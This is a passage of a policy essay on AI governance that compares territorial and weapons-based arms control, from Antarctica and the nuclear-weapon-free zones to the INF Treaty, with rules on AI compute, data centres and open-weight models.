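# Territorial and weapons-based approaches to regulating AI compute and capabilities

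## Rules about places and rules about weapons

In arms control, states agree to restrain their own military power, usually because each expects the others to do the same. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines it as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential, which may apply to the location, amount, readiness or types of forces, weapons or facilities. Rules based on location differ from rules based on type. A territorial approach forbids or limits activities inside a defined place, while a weapons-based approach forbids or limits a kind of weapon, or a weapon-like capability, anywhere.

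Governments and researchers now write both kinds of rule for artificial intelligence. Some depend on where chips, data centres or customers are, and others on what an AI model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Arms control can offer guidance because scholars have studied why some of its agreements have lasted for decades and others have collapsed. It is an imperfect guide, though, because anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy the file, so the model, unlike a warship, can be in many places at once.

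### How arms control divides up

In *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the historian Richard Dean Burns groups arms-control agreements under six techniques. Some agreements limit or reduce the size of armed forces. Some demilitarise, denuclearise or neutralise an area. Some regulate or outlaw specific weapons, and some control the manufacture and sale of arms. Others set laws of war, which govern how armies fight, or try to stabilise the international environment so that a single incident does not set off an unwanted war.

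Burns defines demilitarisation and denuclearisation as the removal or restriction of military forces, weapons and fortifications within a prescribed area of land, water or airspace. Neutralisation applies to a whole country, whose independence and borders are guaranteed so long as it fights only in self-defence. All three apply to particular places. According to Burns, states conclude agreements on specific weapons because they think that the unrestricted use of a weapon, or any use of it, goes beyond the just use of force. If poison gas is too cruel to use in Belgium, it is too cruel to use anywhere, so rules of this kind tend towards worldwide scope.

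The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817 shows how simple a rule about a place can be. During and just after the War of 1812, Britain and the United States began building some of the world's largest warships on the Great Lakes, and neither wanted to go on paying for them. They agreed to limit each side to one vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain, each of no more than a hundred tons and with a single eighteen-pound cannon. The limits did not apply to either navy at sea. Burns records violations of the naval terms, continued fort-building in the region and a US Senate vote during the Civil War to end the agreement. He still ranks it among the most successful American arms-control efforts and considers it the most enduring.

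Burns warns that his categories overlap. A 1967 treaty prohibits weapons of mass destruction in outer space, so it both bans specific weapons and demilitarises a place. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited German troop numbers, demilitarised particular zones and banned Germany from making military aircraft, submarines and tanks. *How to control?*, part of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (EUNPDC), gives another mixed case, the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990. Its limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact were allowed 20,000 tanks each, with further ceilings on armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

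When a rule names both a place and a kind of weapon, it helps to imagine moving the weapon across the boundary. A tank moved east of the Urals no longer counted toward the limits in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear warheads in orbit but not in silos. Both agreements are territorial in the sense above because the weapon's location decides whether the limit applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, prohibits its members from keeping a shell full of nerve agent anywhere.

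Controls on the arms trade are harder to classify. An export-control list names types of goods, as a weapons ban does, but the restriction applies when the goods cross a border, and it often depends on which country they are going to. The usual aim is non-proliferation, which EUNPDC explains as limiting the number of states that have a weapon rather than the number of weapons. This causes friction between the "haves" and the "have nots", since the states that have the weapon keep it while denying it to everyone else. A single state can impose these controls without a treaty. Larsen points out that people came to expect arms control to include a formal treaty, inspections and an enforcement mechanism, but that these are not always necessary.

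### Two meanings of "territorial"

"Territorial" also appears in the legal term "territorial jurisdiction", which means a state's legal power over people, objects and conduct on its own soil. Rules about places and rules about weapons both depend on this power.

The chemical weapons ban is a weapons-based rule with worldwide scope, but states enforce it largely within their own territory. There is no world police force, so if a chemist makes sarin in a garage, the police of that country have to make the arrest under its criminal law. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, sets rules for a place where no state has territorial jurisdiction, so governments have to enforce them through their power over their own space agencies and launch companies.

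Jurisdiction limits both territorial and weapons-based rules for AI, so the common objection that territorial rules cannot work because software crosses borders easily counts against weapons-based rules too. Suppose a country outlaws every model that can design a pathogen, wherever the model may be. Its police can still seize only the servers within its borders and arrest only the people they can reach. Many states claim some power over their citizens abroad and over foreign companies that sell to their residents, but a judgment against someone who never visits and owns nothing in the country is hard to enforce without another government's help. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the point about data and ideas in general, noting that societies use intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law to stop unauthorised copying,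 but that these tools work imperfectly, especially across jurisdictional borders. The paper also warns that such rules may burden law-abiding or domestic developers without deterring foreign ones.

A territorial rule can achieve its aim even if what it restricts continues elsewhere, but a weapons-based rule cannot, so it needs many more states to enforce it through their police and courts.

### Which parts of AI have a location

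A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the network works through examples. Once training ends, the model is, for practical purposes, a file of weights that produces answers when someone loads it onto suitable chips. Running the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, meaning the chips and the computing work they do. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

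Large clusters of AI chips are hard to overlook because they are physical objects that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues describe a 20,000-chip supercomputer at Amazon's cloud business. Each unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 units need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images and permit records are enough to find many such sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's open database *AI data centers* covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

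That leaves more than half of the world's compute unmapped. Sastry and colleagues also caution that a builder could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it. Most developers rent chips from cloud companies, and a customer in one country can rent chips in another.

Some rules have used compute as a stand-in for danger because officials can count it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do and expect any fixed threshold to need revision as algorithms and hardware improve.

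A training run has one or more physical locations while it lasts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts Grok 3, which xAI trained at a single site, with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across many sites under its own coordination. Its example of a looser arrangement is INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model trained with computing power from many contributors in many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres with less bandwidth.

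For now, training remains tied to particular places. Epoch AI's 23 sites would stand near existing gas power plants and average more than 400 megawatts each, so they would be about as easy to spot as other very large data centres. But they could be in several countries, and then no single government would have the whole training run on its territory. Training on volunteers' computers would threaten rules about places more seriously, if anyone can make it work for the largest models.

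Weights are much harder to tie to a place. When a developer keeps them private and sells access, users send requests over the internet, and inference happens on chips that the developer owns or rents, at an address a regulator can find. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and removing the original file afterwards does not remove the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and describes external safeguards such as content filters as trivial to disable once a user has the weights.

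People can run an open-weight model wherever they have enough chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) needs perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas a service in high demand needs thousands in specialised data centres. A popular chatbot therefore runs at sites that can be identified, while a small group running one copy for its own purposes may do so at a location nobody else knows.

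A model's abilities can also spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, and the student acquires some of the teacher's skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model that had much of its teacher's ability in mathematics and coding after fine-tuning that reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the student's original training. A rule that only protects the teacher's weights does not cover distillation.

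### Questions to ask of any such rule

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. Desirability depends above all on military value. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but states have found them much harder to give up because they are so effective. Feasibility depends on clear limits, on whether states can comply and check on one another, and on how many states have to take part. The five questions below mostly concern feasibility, with additions for things that people can copy.

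1. What does the rule restrict? Simple lines have held up better than complicated ones in CNAS's reading of the record, and "no gas" is the model of a simple line. A hundred tons and one cannon will also do, as will a number of chips. "Dangerous capability" is not a line at all until somebody specifies a test for it. EUNPDC makes a similar remark about autonomous functions in weapons, which are intangible and which nobody can count.

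2. How does anyone see a breach? Inspectors may visit, or each state may rely on its own satellites and spies. CNAS notes the catch that openness which reassures a rival can also show the rival where to strike. AI developers have commercial secrets to lose as well.

3. What happens when the restricted thing moves, or when someone copies it? Movement leaves the total unchanged: a tank that crosses the Urals is no longer in Europe. Copying leaves the original where it was and adds another, and no one can later be sure of having found every copy.

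4. Who stays outside the rule? An agreement is easier to reach and keep when it needs only a few states, but they have to be the right ones. CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban is a success if most of the world ratifies it and the states that make or use the weapon do not. With an open-weight model, the outsider may also be a company, or one person with a download.

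5. How does the rule protect civilian use? A landmine has almost no peaceful purpose, while AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military or harmful applications. CNAS judges a ban on all military applications of AI to be probably infeasible and sees more hope in rules on specific uses. A territorial rule can spare civilians by leaving activity outside the boundary alone, or by allowing peaceful work inside it. A weapons-based rule has to say which purposes are legitimate, and somebody then has to tell a legitimate user from one who only claims to be.

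## Antarctica, outer space and the nuclear-weapon-free zones

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the seven states that claimed parts of the continent. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) calls Antarctica the first and only demilitarised continent and the world's first denuclearised zone. Diplomats later tried similar rules in outer space, on the seabed and in regions where hundreds of millions of people live, but those rules were narrower, harder to check by inspection, or dependent on promises from states outside the area.

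### What the Antarctic Treaty restricts

*The Antarctic Treaty*, which the United Nations published in 1961, allows states to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. Article I prohibits any measures of a military nature and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon as examples. Since these are only examples, the ban also covers military activities that the drafters did not list. States may still use soldiers and military equipment for scientific research or another peaceful purpose. An air force plane can therefore fly fuel to a research station, but it cannot practise bombing runs over the ice.

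Article V of the Antarctic Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The ban on explosions includes civil ones, which some engineers then hoped to use to dig harbours and canals. Musto credits Argentina's delegation with doing more than any other to secure the ban. Other uses of nuclear energy remained lawful, and the United States ran a small reactor at its McMurdo station for about ten years from 1962.

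Article VI of the Antarctic Treaty sets the boundary at 60 degrees south and includes the ice shelves. It also preserves every state's rights on the high seas within that area, and maritime law allows ships to carry nuclear weapons there. A submarine may therefore carry nuclear missiles through the Southern Ocean, but its crew may not bring them ashore.

Disputes over sovereignty could easily have prevented the Antarctic Treaty. Argentina, Britain and Chile claimed some of the same territory, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims while reserving the right to make their own. Article IV preserves all these positions, so a state that signs neither gives up its claim nor accepts anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Without these last provisions,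 each new weather station might have looked like a step towards annexation, and governments would have had a reason to send soldiers to guard their own stations.

The inspection rules in Article VII are unusually strong. A state with the right to inspect chooses observers from its own nationals and gives their names to the other inspecting states. These observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect every station and its equipment, as well as ships and aircraft wherever they load or unload cargo or people. Inspecting states may also observe any area from the air. Each party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring, so observers can compare what they find with what the government reported.

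Observers answer only to the courts of their own country while they carry out their duties. Without this rule, a state might arrest an observer for trespassing on territory it claims. The twelve original signatories have the right to inspect, and so do later members for as long as they carry out substantial scientific research in Antarctica.

The treaty provides much less for responding to a breach that an observer finds. Observers' reports go to the states that attend the regular consultative meetings. The parties to a dispute must consult one another, and they can take it to the International Court of Justice only if all of them consent. The treaty has no international inspectorate or schedule of penalties. Article X obliges members to make "appropriate efforts" to see that no one, including outsiders, acts contrary to the treaty, but it does not define those efforts.

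### Why states could agree on Antarctica

Military value is the main obstacle to restraint in the CNAS study, and Antarctica had little of it. Musto does report a worry in Washington that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons there. A ban dealt with that danger without requiring either superpower to bring troops home or dismantle anything, because the continent was already free of serious military forces. Scientists from the twelve countries had also just worked together there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and the treaty continued that cooperation on the same terms.

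These conditions probably also explain much of the inspection article. Rivals could safely open their Antarctic sites to one another because the sites were research huts and there was very little to attack.

American officials at first did not want the Antarctic Treaty to set a precedent, because the United States was then the strongest nuclear power and might oppose the same principles elsewhere. According to Musto, the Eisenhower administration liked that arms control on such an isolated continent would seemingly have no influence on wider disarmament talks. Argentina's delegates, by contrast, celebrated the nuclear provisions as historically significant precedents, and South Africa's thought the treaty might help free the rest of the world from the threat of war. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, came to share their view. He told Congress that the treaty would give the United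 States practical experience of inspections, and that rejecting it would damage the country's credibility when it called for verified arms control elsewhere.

Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, finds that later negotiators took broad inspiration from the Antarctic Treaty but that regional differences limited what they could adapt. People have proposed a similar treaty for the Arctic since 1959. But the Arctic includes Russian and American territory, and both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. The Arctic Council, the region's main forum, is not allowed to discuss military matters. In 2008 five Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, declared that the Arctic Ocean needed no new comprehensive legal regime. An Arctic ban would require Russia and the United States to withdraw forces they already use on land and at sea,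 which no country had to do in Antarctica.

### Outer space and the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 takes several phrases almost word for word from the Antarctic Treaty, but its Article IV applies them only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The rule for orbit is less strict.

The orbital rule restricts a kind of weapon. Under Article IV, members may not put any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, or station such weapons in space in any other way. The article does not ban spy satellites, military communications satellites or even a satellite with a gun. The Soviet Union mounted a cannon on one of its space stations in the 1970s. The rule also does not cover an ordinary intercontinental missile, whose warhead crosses space without going into orbit.

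Article IV allows states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and bans bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon there. Military personnel may take part in scientific and other peaceful work, as in Antarctica. The Soviet cannon would therefore have been unlawful on the Moon. The most likely reason the rules are stricter there than in orbit is again military value, since both superpowers were already using satellites to watch each other and neither had forces on the Moon.

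Inspection also became weaker. Musto records that the United States asked for the unrestricted access it had won in Antarctica. The Soviet Union replied that surprise visits would be unsafe in space, and it obtained reciprocal inspections that required advance approval. The inspections cover stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where there were no manned stations in 1967. They do not cover satellites, so a state that suspects a rival of putting a warhead in orbit has to rely on its own radars, telescopes and spies.

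The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. Soviet negotiators wanted to demilitarise the seabed completely, but the Americans persuaded them to settle for a nuclear ban, which they said would be easier to enforce and would still deal with the greatest threat. The treaty prohibits missile silos dug into the ocean floor but not submarines carrying the same missiles through the water above.

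### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

Interest in a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America grew after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Latin American governments opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in Mexico City in 1967. The treaty covers countries with cities, armies and in some cases nuclear industries. Musto notes that its negotiators dismissed the Antarctic Treaty as having denuclearised an area "of eternal snow".

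That crisis showed that nuclear weapons could end up in a region without any country there building them. Members therefore promise not to test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else store or deploy them on their territory. The ban on hosting is the main obligation that goes beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which nearly all states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. That treaty is usually read as allowing these states to host an ally's weapons, as several NATO members do. Its Article VII preserves the right of groups of states to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories entirely.

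The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance. Each zone member accepts comprehensive safeguards, under which the government declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors verify that none of it has gone into weapons. The inspectors have much less freedom of movement than Antarctic observers, but safeguards let countries keep using their nuclear power stations and laboratories. Safeguards also focus on the material that every nuclear weapon requires.

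The treaty also has its own agency, known by its Spanish initials as OPANAL, with a conference of all 33 members, a council and a permanent secretariat. Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026) consulted officials and experts from every existing zone for *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, a report from the research organisation Open Nuclear Network. They describe OPANAL as often the first place governments in the region turn when a nuclear issue arises. Any member can raise a concern at its regular meetings and can bring up an urgent matter quickly.

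Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with advanced nuclear programmes, now check each other's nuclear material through a joint agency, and a four-party agreement connects that agency's work with the IAEA's. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that committing to both Tlatelolco and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not held back peaceful nuclear work and had made it easier to defend abroad. It is less clear how much of the change was due to the zone. Both countries enriched uranium outside international safeguards in the 1980s, long after Tlatelolco opened for signature. They brought the treaty fully into force only in 1994, after both had returned to civilian rule and set up their joint inspections.

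Tlatelolco binds only its members, and no nuclear power is one, so the treaty has two protocols for outsiders. Protocol I is for countries with territories in the region. Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States have ratified it, so the ban also applies in places such as French Guiana and Puerto Rico. Protocol II is for the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. They promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members, which diplomats call a negative security assurance. All five have ratified it, although some added interpretations that OPANAL still contests. Protocol II is not open to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

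### Four more zones and Mongolia

Governments have since set up zones in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Together with the Latin American zone and Mongolia, which declared itself nuclear-weapon-free in 1992, they cover more than a hundred states and most of the Southern Hemisphere. The table shows their status as Samuel and colleagues recorded it in April 2026. Its last column covers the promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

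| Treaty | Region | Opened for signature | Members that have ratified | Nuclear powers that have ratified the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | 33 | All five |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | 14 | Britain, China, France, Russia |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | 11 | None |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | 43 | Britain, China, France, Russia |
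| Semipalatinsk | Central Asia | 2006 | 5 | Britain, China, France, Russia |

The United States has signed the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia but has not ratified them, so it has not taken on the full legal commitment. It signed the South Pacific protocols in 1996. Pacific officials told Samuel and colleagues that they saw little reason to press the matter now, since it might only cause friction with Washington.

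Each treaty reflects what had happened in its region. Countries had tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and the Treaty of Rarotonga covers radioactive pollution as well as weapons. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs, joined in March 2025. Africa's treaty followed South Africa's decision to dismantle its secret nuclear arsenal. It is the only zone treaty that prohibits members from attacking nuclear installations in the zone. In Central Asia, the Soviet Union had both tested and deployed nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal when it broke up.

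The zones differ at least as much in their capacity to check on their members. Africa's implementing body has a broad mandate but too few staff. Governments send it reports of uneven quality, and it lacks the money to verify them independently on the ground. Central Asia has no permanent body at all. Its five governments meet once a year, in a different country each time, and officials described difficulty retrieving documents they had already signed. Yet Central Asia has the most demanding safeguards. Its treaty is the only one that requires every member to conclude an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. Samuel and colleagues think these safeguards have made up for some of the zone's institutional weakness.

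Mongolia has tried to establish a nuclear-weapon-free zone alone. It lies between Russia and China and could not join the Central Asian zone for geographical and legal reasons. In 2000 its parliament adopted a law that prohibits the stationing and transit of nuclear weapons and applies to the state, individuals, companies and foreigners. In return the five nuclear powers offered political assurances, in letters in October 2000 and declarations in 2012, but refused to make them legally binding. According to Samuel and colleagues, they sympathised with the policy but feared the precedent. A single state can therefore ban nuclear weapons from its territory by ordinary legislation, but it has much less bargaining power than a region when seeking promises from other states.

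### Ships, aircraft and disputed boundaries

The Treaty of Rarotonga bans its members from allowing nuclear weapons to be stationed on their territory, but each member decides for itself whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that may be carrying them. New Zealand turns away nuclear-armed vessels, while Australia receives American warships. The US Navy will neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, so a government that admits its ships may not know whether there are nuclear weapons in its harbour. Frequent visits can also come to resemble a deployment, and there is no obvious number of days in port at which a visit becomes one.

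The nuclear powers have protected their freedom of movement when joining the protocols. Several joined the Pacific protocols with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts. According to Samuel and colleagues, these concern transit, self-defence and the consequences of a breach. A reservation about breaches lets a nuclear power treat its promise as void if a member of the zone breaks the treaty, so the promise is weakest in the sort of crisis when a member would most want to rely on it.

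Southeast Asia tried to cover a much wider area. The Treaty of Bangkok extends to its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and minerals but foreign ships may sail freely. Its protocol would commit the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, and not to use them from within the zone. A submarine in those waters could then not lawfully fire a nuclear weapon at any target, however distant. The zone includes much of the South China Sea and some of the world's busiest shipping routes, so the restriction would matter to any navy that operates there.

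Central Asia had fewer of these problems because it has no coast on the open ocean and its negotiators defined the territory narrowly. Samuel and colleagues suggest that outside recognition is easier to obtain when the area is tightly defined and verification is strong, but the evidence is a comparison of a few regions that differ in many other ways. The United States has not ratified the Central Asian protocol, so a narrow boundary is evidently not enough by itself.

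Even a boundary on land can be disputed. Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a British and American military base, belongs to the Chagos Archipelago, whose sovereignty Britain and Mauritius have long contested. The archipelago's status has complicated the African zone from the start. The African commission still has no settled procedure for raising the conduct of outside powers.

Newer technology has reopened the question of what the zones cover. Nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons do not breach a ban on nuclear weapons, but they still worry Pacific governments because of the region's experience with radioactive contamination. Samuel and colleagues found little interest in the region in rewriting the treaty. They expect members to consult under the existing text, which is slower but avoids renegotiating the original bargain.

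### The Bangkok protocol in 2026

Serious talks between the nuclear powers and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members make up the Bangkok zone, began in 2012. The two sides agreed on parts of the protocol text, but the nuclear powers still wanted reservations that ASEAN refused to accept. ASEAN's chair leads the talks, but the chair changes every year and has many other tasks. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that this had made the effort less consistent.

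China has moved furthest towards signing. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister announced that China had committed to sign without reservation once the documents were ready, according to TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*. The article also cited Malaysian state media reports that Russia had agreed to sign and that the United States was still reviewing the text.

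ASEAN's leaders responded in May 2026 that they would welcome the signature of any nuclear power that confirmed in writing beforehand that it was ready to sign and ratify without reservations, according to The Philippine Herald's *Leaders Call For 'Safe, Secure' Use Of Nuclear Energy In Southeast Asian*. This would let ASEAN accept one signature without waiting for all five. The leaders also encouraged their experts to look for ways to bridge the remaining differences.

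The zone's executive committee met in Manila on 19 July 2026 (ASEAN 2026). Bernama's *Security, Human Rights Top ASEAN Topics During 59th AMM And Related Meetings* reports that the foreign ministers also discussed accession to the protocol that month. Around September, Cambodia's ambassador to the United Nations welcomed the readiness of some nuclear powers to sign and ratify unconditionally, and urged the rest to follow (Туан, *Камбоджа и АСЕАН с общ призив*). That wording suggests that ASEAN had been promised signatures but had not yet received them. Ratification by China would give Southeast Asia its first legal assurance, but would not settle the dispute with the other navies.

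### Missiles fired from outside

None of these treaties can stop a nuclear missile fired from outside the zone, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The protocols offer a promise but no physical defence, and in most zones the promise is incomplete. The zones also do not reduce anyone's arsenal. In a statement for Tlatelolco's 59th anniversary, the members of OPANAL (2026) put the number of nuclear weapons in the world at about 12,241. Similarly, a country that keeps a dangerous AI model out of its own data centres is still exposed to people who run the same model abroad.

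Samuel and colleagues accept that nuclear-weapon-free zones cannot protect states from every form of nuclear coercion, but argue that they have other benefits. If no member hosts nuclear weapons, outside powers cannot include the region in their plans for basing and forward deployment. If no member builds them, its neighbours have less reason to prepare to build their own in case they need them later. Conflicts between neighbours then stay conventional, and nuclear powers have fewer places where a crisis could escalate.

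Mongolia's history is good evidence for the point about basing. During the Cold War it hosted Soviet military bases, which exposed it to the risk of becoming a nuclear target in a war between other countries. Once the bases had gone, foreign planners had less reason to target it, although the same missiles could still reach it. For a country in that position, a ban on deployment reduces the danger of attack even though it cannot stop a missile.

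The claim about regional restraint is harder to test, because success means that no one built or deployed the weapons. Samuel and colleagues rely heavily on officials and experts from the zones, who know them best but have reasons to judge them favourably. Governments also tend to set up zones where they have already decided against nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its arsenal before the African treaty opened for signature, and Kazakhstan gave up its inherited warheads in the 1990s, a decade before the Central Asian treaty. In those cases the treaty made an earlier decision harder to reverse, which has some value when governments change and old rivalries return. There is much less evidence that a zone can persuade governments to decide against nuclear weapons in the first place. Europe, South Asia and Northeast Asia, where governments have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, have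 no regional nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty.

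## The INF Treaty and the move from a European limit to a worldwide ban

A nuclear-weapon-free zone does not restrict missiles outside its boundary. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union argued for six years over whether a treaty on medium-range missiles should apply only in Europe, as the Soviet Union wanted, or worldwide, as the United States wanted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they kept them.

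### From 300 systems in Europe to none anywhere

The dispute began with the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres, which entered service in 1977. It travelled on its own launch vehicle, so its crew could hide it and move it quickly. According to the history in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the SS-20 could hit Western Europe from its western bases, and Alaska and most of Asia from its eastern ones. NATO replied in 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe and an offer to negotiate.

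The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a once-secret American staff paper, records the main offers, which concerned American and Soviet missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union at first also wanted to count aircraft and the British and French nuclear forces.

| Date | Who proposed it | In Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | United States | None | None |
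| Start of talks | Soviet Union | 300 missiles and aircraft per side | No limit |
| March 1983 | United States | Part of an equal worldwide total | Part of the same total |
| October 1983 | Soviet Union | About 140 SS-20 launchers, no new American missiles | No more SS-20s once a European agreement was in force |
| November 1985 | United States | 140 launchers per side | Soviet cuts in the same proportion |
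| January 1986 | Soviet Union | None | No cuts in the first stage |
| February 1986 | United States | None by the end of 1989 | None by the end of 1989 |
| October 1986 | Both, in principle | None | 100 warheads per side |
| July 1987 | Soviet Union, accepting the American position | None | None |

The Soviet Union therefore made the move from a regional limit to a worldwide ban. The Americans offered several compromises, but each also restricted the missiles in Asia. The agency's paper attributes the result to American persistence and allied unity. One of the negotiating governments wrote that paper for the Senate, so it might be expected to favor this explanation.

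Reagan and Gorbachev reached the 100-warhead compromise in Reykjavik. It would have left the Soviet Union with 33 SS-20s in Asia and allowed the United States 100 warheads on its own territory. Gorbachev then made any agreement depend on limits on American missile defence research, and dropped that condition only in February 1987. The final step, in July, also covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Negotiators called this step the "double global zero" because it eliminated both range classes.

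*Milestones*, a State Department history, reports that several NATO members feared that going to zero would leave them too exposed to the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces, but that European public opinion strongly favoured it.

### Missiles that could come back

A European limit needed an eastern boundary. Soviet negotiators first offered to keep SS-20s east of the Urals, at about 60 degrees east, and later moved the line to 80 degrees. At the latitude of Moscow, that second line is about 4,200 kilometres from Berlin, within an SS-20's range, so a missile based there would comply with the limit but could still threaten the people the limit was supposed to protect.

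The Soviet Union could have solved the range problem by accepting a line much further east, but crews could have driven the mobile missiles back across any line. An agreement that removed all SS-20s from Europe but allowed hundreds in Siberia would have protected Europe only as long as those missiles stayed in Siberia.

A limit that applied only to Europe could have made Asian governments less safe, since the Soviet Union might move its surplus missiles towards them. NATO had also ruled out any agreement that shifted the threat to the Far East. Edward Rowny, who advised the American government on arms control, recalled that Japan and China both pressed Moscow to accept a limit of zero. They told Soviet diplomats that the US Senate would find a ban easier to verify than a limited number of missiles, and that missiles left in Asia could be moved to target Europe, but they said little about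 their own safety.

It is harder to say how much this pressure mattered. On a visit to Beijing in December 1987, Rowny said the treaty would have been impossible without Asian help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty*, though as a visiting diplomat he had reason to flatter his hosts. But Soviet officials had told the Americans that the appeals from China, Japan and South Korea had some effect, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* quotes Gorbachev as saying he was giving up the last 100 warheads "to accommodate the Asian countries".

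Another of his reasons was that the United States claimed the right to put 100 warheads in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory, if the Soviet Union kept 100 in Asia. This prospect helps to explain why Moscow stopped asking for a regional limit, which the Americans and the Asian states would not accept because the missiles were mobile.

### Why zero was easier to check

If the Reykjavik compromise had become the treaty, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s in Siberia, so a satellite photograph of one there would not have shown a violation. To find a breach, American analysts would have had to count every missile at about the same time and be sure they had counted none twice. Under a total ban, one clear photograph of an SS-20 after the deadline for destruction is evidence of a violation.

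Any missiles that a treaty allows also need upkeep. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency notes that negotiators could not ban production or flight tests while they expected each side to keep some missiles, since an army that has missiles wants to test them. Once both sides had agreed to eliminate their missiles within three years, they banned production and testing as well. A factory or a test flight could then reveal cheating before either side deployed a missile.

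The United States then dropped its demand to inspect any site where it suspected hidden missiles. A worldwide ban made such inspections less necessary, and the Americans also did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right to enter sensitive American facilities or private property.

In 1987 the United States argued only that a ban would be simpler to monitor than a regional limit. Verifying a regional limit is still possible, and Moritz Kütt, Ulrich Kühn and Dmitry Stefanovich have since written in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about using cameras to monitor geographical limits on arms.

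### Destroying the missiles

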